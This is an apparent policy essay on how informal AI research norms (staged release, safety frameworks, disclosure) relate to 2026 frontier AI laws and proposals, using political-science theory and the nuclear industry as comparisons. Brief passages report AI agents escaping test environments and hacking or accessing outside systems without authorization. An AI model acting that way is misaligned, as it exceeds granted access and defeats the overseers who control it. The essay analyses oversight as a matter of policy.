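# How informal research norms interact with formal rules on frontier AI safety

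## What counts as a norm, what counts as a rule, and how the two interact

Research norms in artificial intelligence (AI) are shared expectations about how the people who build and study AI models should behave, such as what to test before a release, what to publish, and whom to tell about a flaw. Many of these norms took hold without any law requiring them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that touch on some of these practices, and the White House has made requests of its own. These laws and requests mostly focus on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, and on developers, the companies that train them.

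When a government writes a rule about something researchers already do, the existing norm might make the rule easier to write and enforce. Or the norm might work well enough that no rule is needed. The two might also interfere with each other, for instance if developers who fear lawsuits include less in their safety reports. Each of these views has some merit, and the answer probably differs from one practice to another.

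In a staged release, a developer first releases a model to a few users, or in weaker versions, and widens access later. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A safety report, which many developers call a system card or model card, comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. Rival developers sometimes let one another test their models for mistakes.

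### Telling a norm from a rule

The most useful distinction between formal and informal rules for this report comes from political science. *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (Helmke and Levitsky 2003) defines an institution as a rule or set of rules that shapes and constrains what people do. Formal institutions are "openly codified" rules, which people establish and communicate through channels widely accepted as official. Informal institutions are "socially shared rules, usually unwritten", which people create, communicate and enforce outside those channels. Under these definitions, statutes, regulations and orders are formal rules, and norms are informal institutions.

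Helmke and Levitsky rejected two simpler ways of separating formal rules from informal ones. Under the first, whatever the state does is formal and whatever society does is informal. But legislatures and courts run partly on unwritten rules, and churches and political parties have official rulebooks. Under the second, an outsider, usually the state, enforces formal rules, while norms are self-enforcing. But mafia bosses and officials who run organized corruption enforce unwritten rules on other people. Both objections also apply to AI, since a developer has official written policies without being a state, and a government official can pressure a developer without any written rule.

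The harder problem is telling a norm from a habit. Helmke and Levitsky borrow an example from the political scientist Daniel Brinks. People take off their coats in a restaurant because the room is warm, and nobody minds if a diner keeps a coat on. Men take off their hats in church because there is a rule, and others will rebuke a man who doesn't. Only the hat example involves an institution, because other people sanction those who break the rule.

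Evidence that every AI developer does something doesn't show that doing it is a norm. If every developer published benchmark scores when it launched a model, that could be a norm, but good scores also sell models, so a company that felt no obligation to anyone would publish them anyway. To find out whether benchmark reporting is a norm or just a common practice, one would have to look at how other developers reacted when one of them left the scores out.

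Helmke and Levitsky also distinguish norms from ineffective laws, organizations, and culture. When everybody ignores a law, a norm has not necessarily replaced it; there may be no rule in operation. Organizations are actors, and norms are among the rules they follow. Culture consists of shared values, whereas a norm rests on shared expectations. A laboratory can therefore be full of people who care a great deal about safety and still have no norm about what to publish, and people can share a norm that they privately think is silly.

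An AI researcher or developer who breaks a norm faces professional penalties. Helmke and Levitsky's general list of informal sanctions is broader, ranging from hostile remarks, gossip and ostracism to the use of hit men. A researcher who publishes a dangerous flaw before telling the developer can lose standing with colleagues, and a job offer as a result. Developers can refuse early model access to an outside tester they no longer trust. Other researchers can decline to cite work, or to use a benchmark, that they think someone has rigged. Public criticism is the sanction that most easily reaches a whole company. A developer with a leading model can annoy many researchers and keep all its customers, so the damage probably comes mostly through hiring, because those researchers are the people it wants to recruit.

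These penalties are hard to document. A researcher who doesn't get the job seldom learns why. Helmke and Levitsky warn that informal rules are often enforced in subtle or hidden ways, and they think there is "probably no substitute for intensive fieldwork". They would want an investigator to establish what people expect of each other, which community the expectation covers, and how its members punish a breach. The community deserves more attention than it usually gets, because security researchers, university scientists and a developer's employees may all talk about "responsible" publication but have different rules in mind and face punishment from different people.

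### Four ways a norm and a rule can meet

Even a real norm may not matter much. Helmke and Levitsky put the point in a kind of algebra. Write FI for a formal institution, II for an informal one, and X and Y for two different outcomes. If the formal rule leads to X with or without the norm, the norm is idle and an analyst can leave it out:

FI (+ II) = X
FI (− II) = X

If adding the norm changes the outcome, it has to be part of the explanation:

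FI (− II) = X
FI (+ II) = Y

This standard is hard to meet for AI because it requires comparing places or periods that had the same law but different norms, and there are only a few frontier developers to compare.

Where the norm does make a difference, Helmke and Levitsky, building on earlier work by Hans-Joachim Lauth, classify the cases by two questions. The first is whether the formal rule is effective, in the sense that authorities routinely enforce it and people routinely comply. The second is whether the norm and the rule are aligned. In 2003 they framed this second question around goals, asking whether what people want from the norm is compatible with what they expect the formal rule to produce. In the journal version, Helmke and Levitsky (2004) framed it around outcomes, asking whether the norm and the rule lead to similar or different results. The later wording suits AI better because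 outsiders can sometimes see what a company did but can rarely establish what it wanted.

Crossing the two questions gives four types.

| | Formal rule is effective | Formal rule is ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and rule lead to similar outcomes | Complementary | Substitutive |
| Norm and rule lead to different outcomes | Accommodating | Competing |

A complementary norm fills the gaps in a working rule. Helmke and Levitsky's example is the United States Senate, where unwritten "folkways" lead new members to serve an apprenticeship, specialize and treat colleagues with courtesy. Donald Matthews, who described these folkways, thought the Senate could hardly operate as it did without them. The counterpart in AI might be a law that requires developers to publish test results but lets them choose the tests. Researchers' shared sense of which tests are respectable would then fill that gap.

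Accommodating norms also exist alongside effective rules, but people use them to avoid a rule's effects without breaking it. After Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, Chile's governing coalition inherited a constitution with a very strong presidency and an electoral system that favored majorities. Its leaders wanted to hold together a broad alliance of parties but couldn't change the constitution, so they shared power through informal arrangements that followed its letter but not its spirit. The Chilean case suggests that defeating a rule's purpose is not always bad. It would be less welcome if AI developers adopted a common style of safety report that met every legal requirement but contained no useful information.

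In Ghana, Robert Price found that most civil servants expected social penalties, such as losing standing in their community, if they put the rules of the bureaucracy ahead of their kin. Their families and villages counted on them for jobs and favors. This expectation is a competing norm because following it requires breaking the formal rule, and weak enforcement means that breaking the rule carries little risk. The same conflict could arise in a company where the law requires accident reports, no authority checks, and colleagues treat anyone who reports as disloyal.

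Substitutive norms achieve what a formal rule was meant to achieve but did not. In the 1990s, few Mexican politicians trusted the country's electoral courts, so officials of the national government and the opposition National Action Party settled disputed elections through gentlemen's agreements called *concertacesiones*. As the courts gained credibility, opposition leaders had less reason to bargain in private. Developers who let outsiders test their models where no law requires it are in a comparable position, except that in Mexico the formal institution already existed.

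The distinction matters because the types should respond differently to new law. Helmke and Levitsky expect complementary and accommodating norms to shift when lawmakers change the content of a rule, because its gaps and unwanted effects change too. Substitutive norms should weaken when enforcement improves, and competing norms could give way to either change. But a substitutive norm can give some people a stake in keeping it, and they may resist the formal rule that would replace it. Helmke and Levitsky leave open whether such norms are a product of weak formal institutions, a cause of them, or both. The same question underlies the disagreement between people who see voluntary AI safety practices as a stepping stone to regulation and people who see them as a way of avoiding it.

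### Where the table fits AI badly

The table works only if there is a formal rule to compare the norm with, and many AI practices came before any such rule. Helmke and Levitsky recognize that norms can predate formal rules. They call a norm "reactive" if people created it in response to formal rules and "spontaneous" if it arose independently, like customary law or obligations to kin. But they define a substitutive norm by reference to outcomes that formal institutions "were expected, but have failed, to generate", and in the early years of safety reports and staged releases there was often no formal institution to expect anything from. Calling those practices substitutive therefore stretches the term to cover missing rules as well as ineffective ones, which seems reasonable and is convenient, but goes beyond their definition.

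Another problem arises when a rule's drafters copy an existing norm, as they did with SB 53, California's frontier AI law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to check their claims. If the norm was the template, the law will resemble it, so the resemblance is not evidence that the norm supports the law. Showing that would require knowing whether developers behaved differently after the law was adopted, and in which direction.

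People may write a practice into law to contain it, even if they don't approve of it. President Carlos Menem of Argentina made extensive use of decrees that exceeded his constitutional powers. Opposition politicians wanted to regulate the practice, so they agreed to add a provision for emergency decrees to the 1994 constitution. Helmke and Levitsky treat this as the conversion of a competing norm into a formal rule.

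A norm's origin also affects how it is likely to change. Helmke and Levitsky predict that reactive norms will change quickly when formal rules change, while spontaneous norms, which depend on other incentives, will change less and more slowly. It is not obvious which kind the AI practices are. Researchers have scientific reasons to share benchmarks regardless of what legislators do. But a developer that publishes a safety framework partly to head off legislation is reacting to a law that doesn't exist yet, and the reactive-spontaneous distinction doesn't account for that.

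Written promises are hard to classify for a different reason. A safety framework is public and written, so it hardly resembles an unwritten understanding among peers, but no legislature passed it either. The closest equivalent in political science may be the official rules of a private organization, such as a party's statutes. A framework can operate within the company as a formal rule that employees have to follow, but for outsiders it is a promise that the company can usually rewrite.

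A voluntary commitment is a written public promise by a developer that no law compels, and it stands between a norm and a formal rule. For example, the accord that several developers signed at the White House in September 2026 is a written document that carries the president's signature, as a formal rule might, but it relies on the signers to enforce it, as a norm does. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that nobody had announced any means of enforcing the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported Trump's explanation that the signers would be kept honest by "policing each other".

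The distinction matters because a voluntary commitment has little force of its own. If a developer abandons one, any penalty has to come from people who think companies should keep their published promises, and that expectation is itself a norm. A legislature can add legal consequences by making it unlawful to break a published promise, even if the wording of the promise stays the same.

Horak and Restel (2016), in *A Dynamic Typology of Informal Institutions*, tested the four-part table against the literature on guanxi, the Chinese practice of personal ties that carry a mutual obligation to return favors. They found 104 relevant studies and dropped 30 that had no direct bearing on how guanxi affects formal institutions. From the remaining 74, they extracted the main statements, grouped similar ones and drew a general finding from each group.

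Guanxi fitted none of the four types perfectly. Many studies described it as substitutive, a stand-in for courts and regulations that businesses could not rely on. Many others described it as competing, because the trust within a network also makes it a safe place for bribery. Studies published after 2000 were particularly hard to classify, since by then China's formal institutions were neither plainly ineffective nor plainly effective. Horak and Restel therefore added a middle column for formal institutions "in transition". A norm in that column can be auxiliary, helping the new institutions become effective, or suppressing, holding them back. They concluded that guanxi does both at once.

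The review has weaknesses. Sorting statements into groups requires judgment, as Horak and Restel acknowledge, and their results list a single 2003 study under substitutive, competing and auxiliary. Guanxi is also a very broad category. It includes both a gift to an official and a long friendship with a supplier, which probably affect the law differently. Some of the misfit may come from using one label for so much. Helmke and Levitsky had in any case allowed that a norm could belong to more than one type and could change over time.

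For AI, it makes sense to keep the table but use it to ask narrower questions. Whether AI norms support AI law is too broad to be a promising question, as is whether guanxi supports Chinese law. But evidence could show whether, at a particular date, the custom of reporting flaws privately supports a particular duty to report incidents. The middle column is also useful. We cannot tell a complementary norm from a substitutive one without knowing whether authorities routinely enforce the law, and most of the relevant laws are too new for anyone to say whether they will.

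### The formal rules in December 2026

California's SB 53 binds developers and has been in effect since January, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act is also binding. It requires developers to register with the state by January 1, 2027, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. Illinois has a binding law too, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect in 2027. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described it as modeled on the California and New York bills. In all three states, a developer can meet some of its obligations by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

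The European Union's AI Act is a binding regulation. The code of practice for general-purpose models that goes with it is voluntary.

Nothing comparable binds developers at the federal level in the United States. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 instructs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement. The September White House accord between the president and the companies is also voluntary, although the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

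That deadline comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which also identifies three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. Representative Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. All three would bind developers if passed, but Congress has not passed any of them so far.

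## The view that norms prepare and strengthen the law

Some people see research norms as an early stage of regulation. Developers and researchers find out which safety practices work, competition spreads the good ones, and legislators then make them compulsory for every company, including those that would never have adopted them by choice. People who hold this view mostly want more law, and they expect legislators to write better rules if they can start from practices companies have already tried.

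### The Race to the Top

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, calls his version of the argument the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how this might work: other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract the best recruits, which pushes rivals to match them, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

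Amodei's most specific example is recruiting. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for a particular practice. He asks each candidate who accepts an offer to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few do so, he reports, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

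If this is right, the professional penalties behind AI norms are stronger than they look from outside, because a developer that neglects a practice loses people to a competitor and learns why. But Amodei calls the practice "X" and gives no example, so readers cannot check whether the rivals' interest led them to adopt anything they would not have adopted anyway.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the signal is reliable. He points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to show that they fit its culture, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision. The rejected company then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, and a norm can work well even when people follow it for mixed reasons. The worry is more serious if candidates tend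 to praise practices that are easy to see from outside, since those may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

Mowshowitz's main objection to racing to the top is that it also speeds up the race. Anthropic builds ever more capable models partly to set an example, which pushes its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. This trade-off might be worth it if the leading safety practices were good enough to handle what the race produces, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's are still "woefully inadequate".

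Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes that a leading company has more influence on others and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In defense, he says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

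Amodei's position is harder to defend because of a footnote in his essay. He writes there that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Anthropic could then have some of the good influence while adding less pressure to speed up development, which is roughly what Mowshowitz suggests. How much influence it would lose by being second is a difficult empirical question.

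Amodei does not think the race is enough. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Recruits can put pressure on a company that wants to hire them, but they have much less influence over one that can hire people who don't care about the practice, and that is the company a law would need to reach.

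### From principles to rules

If practices mature over time, legislators have to decide how much detail to write into law at each stage. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing a requirement. A principle might state that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a specific rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol.

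Specific rules give developers more certainty than principles do and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they adapt less well, can quickly go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues treat the choice as a spectrum, so some requirements can be more specific than others. They recommend that policymakers begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. The law should then probably become more rule-based over time.

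Schuett and colleagues' case depends on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that developers can cope with some regulatory uncertainty. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more specific rules from the start.

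In this argument, while the law uses only the general term "safe", the norms competent developers follow largely determine what it means, and regulators learn by watching those developers. This requires enough government staff to do the watching. If a legislature enacts the principles but never funds the staff, a developer can say that whatever it already does is safe, and nobody in government will know enough to disagree. Someone must also write the specific rules later, by which time the developers may be richer and better at lobbying.

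Since 2024, the assumption that practices are new has also become outdated for some practices but not others. Developers have published safety frameworks for years, and SB 53 already requires large developers to do so. Other practices are only weeks old. A single date for moving from principles to rules therefore makes little sense, as one would expect if each requirement has its own place on the spectrum.

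### Four legal routes

The simplest way for a practice to gain legal force is for a statute to copy it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin tried this with the original FRONTIER Act, proposed in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements: model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and ongoing assessments, with duties that vary by developer size. Developers had already tried most of these voluntarily. Copying a practice into law extends it to companies that never adopted it, but also locks in the version that existed when the law was drafted.

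A legislature can let a legal duty change with research practice, without rewriting the law, by referring to the practice instead of describing it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A researcher who publishes a better test can, in effect, raise the legal standard without a new vote. But someone has to decide what the state of the art is. If regulators leave that to developers, a group of developers could keep the standard low by all declining to improve their tests.

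Courts faced a similar problem in negligence cases long before AI. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and courts can judge what is reasonable by looking at what others in the industry do. *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a US federal appeals court in 1932, is the classic case on the limits of this approach. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when they met a gale, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed weather forecasts that would have kept them in shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

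Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. A developer that skipped a test all its competitors run would struggle to defend itself in court, and one that ran only the usual tests could still lose if a cheap and obvious precaution was available. This fits the view that norms strengthen the law, because judges can use the norm as a starting point and the possibility of liability gives companies a reason to improve on it.

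Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, he argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. But he doesn't think liability alone is enough, and the difficulty of proving causation supports him. A plaintiff has to show that the missing precaution caused the harm, which is fairly easy with a storm and a radio but could be very hard with a model whose behavior its own developers don't fully understand.

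A norm can also gain legal force when a company promises in writing to follow it. Consumer protection law commonly forbids companies to deceive the public, and a company that announces a safety policy and quietly ignores it may be doing that. The US Federal Trade Commission built much of its early work on internet privacy by acting against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though no law had specified what those policies should contain. A safety framework could become enforceable in the same way if it contains commitments specific enough to be broken.

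In November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the development of superintelligence.

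Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies have said. It opens with an incident in July in which AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. It then quotes executives, including Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

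These are warnings, though, and a deception case requires a misleading statement. The plaintiffs allege nearly the opposite, that the companies described the danger accurately and went ahead anyway. A ruling for the plaintiffs would show that judges will use a developer's own words against it, but it would do little to settle whether a safety framework is a binding promise. A smaller case about one abandoned commitment would be more informative. When Bot Mutiny reported on the suit the day after it was filed, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

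### Protecting the people who enforce norms

A norm depends on people willing to object when someone breaks it. In AI, many of the people who know enough to object work for the company concerned, which can fire them.

Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. The public also learned that month that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop such agreements and set up anonymous channels for raising concerns. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers people who report illegal activity, and that many of the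 risks that worried them came from activity that was not yet illegal.

If a company breaks a norm that isn't also in a statute, an employee who reports the breach can't point to a crime and may have no protection, which is a serious problem for informal enforcement.

SB 53 closes part of the gap in California. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but need not show that the company broke a law. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

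The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may fall outside it. It also covers reports made to officials and managers, so it does little for an employee who speaks to a journalist or signs an open letter, even though professional communities often enforce their norms through public criticism.

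Employees who write open letters can also protect themselves by signing in large numbers. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Amodei called for a slower pace in September and outlined legislation in November, and by early December a bill in Congress addressed the same subject. The optimistic view predicts this order of events, but the order doesn't show that the letter caused what followed. In his September essay, Amodei attributed his change of mind partly to how fast AI had been advancing since roughly the summer.

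### The nuclear industry's example

The American nuclear power industry has a longer record of combining peer pressure with regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which included staff from other companies, inspected and graded each plant. INPO then discussed the grades in private with the companies' chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant had to face peers who knew about it.

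The political scientist Joseph Rees told INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that a serious accident at any plant would damage every company that owned a plant, which gave well-run companies a selfish reason to care about badly run ones.

INPO's criticism sometimes failed to bring change on its own. For years it criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's president then told the company that its senior management was at fault, and its top executives left in 1988.

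INPO had seen the management problem at Peach Bottom early and could describe it with the authority of people who ran similar plants, but it had no way to make the company listen until the regulator shut the plant down. The shutdown probably also made INPO's criticism more frightening to other companies, since they could now see what might follow if they ignored it.

The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging for AI. Congress has not given any agency comparable power over frontier models, so a group of AI developers that criticized one of its members would have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back it up. The electricity companies of the 1980s mostly served separate territories and lost little by showing each other how they ran their reactors, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. As with the nuclear companies, though, a disaster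 at one AI developer would probably make the public angry at all of them.

### What companies and legislators now propose

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for federal legislation. As Stanton reports them, companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly an employee's access. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

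The first two principles mostly extend what developers already do, though they add an important government veto. The later ones have much less practice behind them. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. According to Gould and Bostock (2026), Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, but Amodei wants 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, their paper, tests 14-day and 60-day waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The delays were limited because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

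Norms usually come before the law, but here the order is partly reversed. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the principles, so the company adopted the practice with the law already in mind. This may still be useful, since legislators can learn from a trial at one company whether a waiting period is workable. But a 14-day wait at a company that chose the rule is weak evidence of how a 60- or 90-day wait would work at a company that resents it.

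Members of Congress have taken up several of the same ideas. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three current federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Both bills rely on independent organizations to check developers. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation was needed to require them at all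 AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, limit how quickly capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

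The SAFE AI Act appears to show that a voluntary practice can supply the content of a bill even when the bill's sponsors think the practice has failed. The sponsors' outline would make safety frameworks and incident reporting compulsory, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In the same announcement, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments, and promised a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise".

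Anthropic's own lobbying is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the Race to the Top. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's principles, published six weeks later, are much stronger. The criticism may have changed the company's position, which would be an example of informal pressure improving a proposed law. But a company that helps to establish a norm also gains influence over the law that follows, and in October Anthropic used that influence to seek weaker rules than Congress was already considering.

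## The view that norms can do the work of law

Other people see existing safety practices as a reason to legislate less. They argue that if developers already test their models and keep improving the tests, a statute would mostly fix the practice in place or hinder it. They usually call such practices soft law. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* uses the law professor Gary Marchant's definition, under which soft law creates substantive expectations that are "not directly enforceable by government". This includes professional guidelines, private technical standards and voluntary commitments.

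### The case for soft law

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has defended soft law for years, begins with the fact that technology changes faster than legislators can respond, which he and others call the pacing problem. In 2022 he cited driverless cars as an example. Members of both parties wanted a federal law, observers predicted one every year, and Congress kept failing to pass it. He argued that even people who want strict regulation of AI need a backup plan in case they don't get it.

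Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law, while a developer can strengthen or weaken its own testing policy in weeks. Developers also know far more than any agency about how their models behave, so a regulator would need their help to write a detailed test.

Thierer expects norms to work alongside existing law. He points out that the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair and deceptive practices, other agencies can recall dangerous products, and courts can award damages. He would rely on soft law before harm occurs and on general law afterwards, with few rules written specially for AI. This position is easier to defend than pure self-regulation, but it works best for harms that a court can compensate, and much of the debate about frontier AI concerns harms too large for that.

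The Brookings paper, which predates ChatGPT, treats soft law as a partner to regulation. It recommends regulation where failures could seriously harm people and products develop no faster than governments can make rules, with self-driving cars as the main example. For most software it favors soft law, and it suggests that legislators later build on the practices that have worked. Frontier models don't fit this scheme well, because their failures could do great harm but they develop very fast. For fast-moving fields, the paper recommends that legislators address broad matters such as transparency and leave the details to experts, which is close to what California did with SB 53.

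The paper, from a Brookings program that Microsoft helps to fund, also cites Wi-Fi as a success for soft law. But a manufacturer that ignores the Wi-Fi standard makes a device that won't connect, so the standard is largely self-enforcing. A developer that skips a safety test still has a product that works just as well, and it reaches the market sooner.

### When groups govern themselves

In the early 1980s the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and their neighbors in Shasta County, a rural part of northern California where cattle often strayed onto other people's land. In some areas the law made the cattle's owner pay for the damage, and in others it generally didn't. Ellickson reported in *Order Without Law* (1991) that this difference hardly mattered and that the neighbors largely governed themselves. In both kinds of area, neighbors expected owners to control their animals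 and make up for any damage, few people knew the law accurately, and hardly anyone sued.

People kept a rough mental account of favors and injuries and let small ones cancel out. When a neighbor persistently broke the norm, others started with complaints and gossip. If those failed, they might threaten to harm the animals, and occasionally someone carried out the threat.

Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups develop norms that serve their members' welfare in everyday dealings. A group is close-knit if power is spread broadly among its members and they can easily learn how the others behave. Frontier developers partly qualify, because there are few of them and researchers who change jobs carry gossip between them. But the developers keep valuable secrets from one another, and most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are outside the group.

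Ellickson recognized that norms can neglect outsiders and the future. Nineteenth-century whalers had workable norms for deciding which ship owned a harpooned whale, but those norms did nothing to stop them from killing too many whales. In Shasta County, when a motorist hit a cow, the parties were often strangers, and insurers and lawyers played a much larger part than in disputes between neighbors. The public and an AI developer are more like the motorist and the rancher than like two ranchers who share a fence.

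The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who sent too many and kept half of each fine. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements of this kind tended to share.

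| Ostrom's condition | Frontier developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries, including who belongs | Weak: companies choose which commitments to sign |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Fairly strong: developers write most of their own |
| Members can help change the rules | Strong for developers, weak for everyone else |
| Monitors who are members or answer to them | Weak: developers mostly monitor themselves |
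| Penalties that grow with repeated or serious breaches | Missing |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Missing |
| Government accepts the group's right to organize | Present in Washington for now |
| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Barely begun |

The comparison is loose, since developers don't share a pasture. The closest thing they share is public trust, as the nuclear companies did.

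Monitoring is probably the hardest condition to meet. Anyone in Törbel could count cows, but a developer can't see what its rivals are training in their own data centers. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. These disclosures are useful, but they depend on each company's willingness to report on itself. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* revealed in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In that case journalists did the monitoring, and by then it was too late for the warnings to help.

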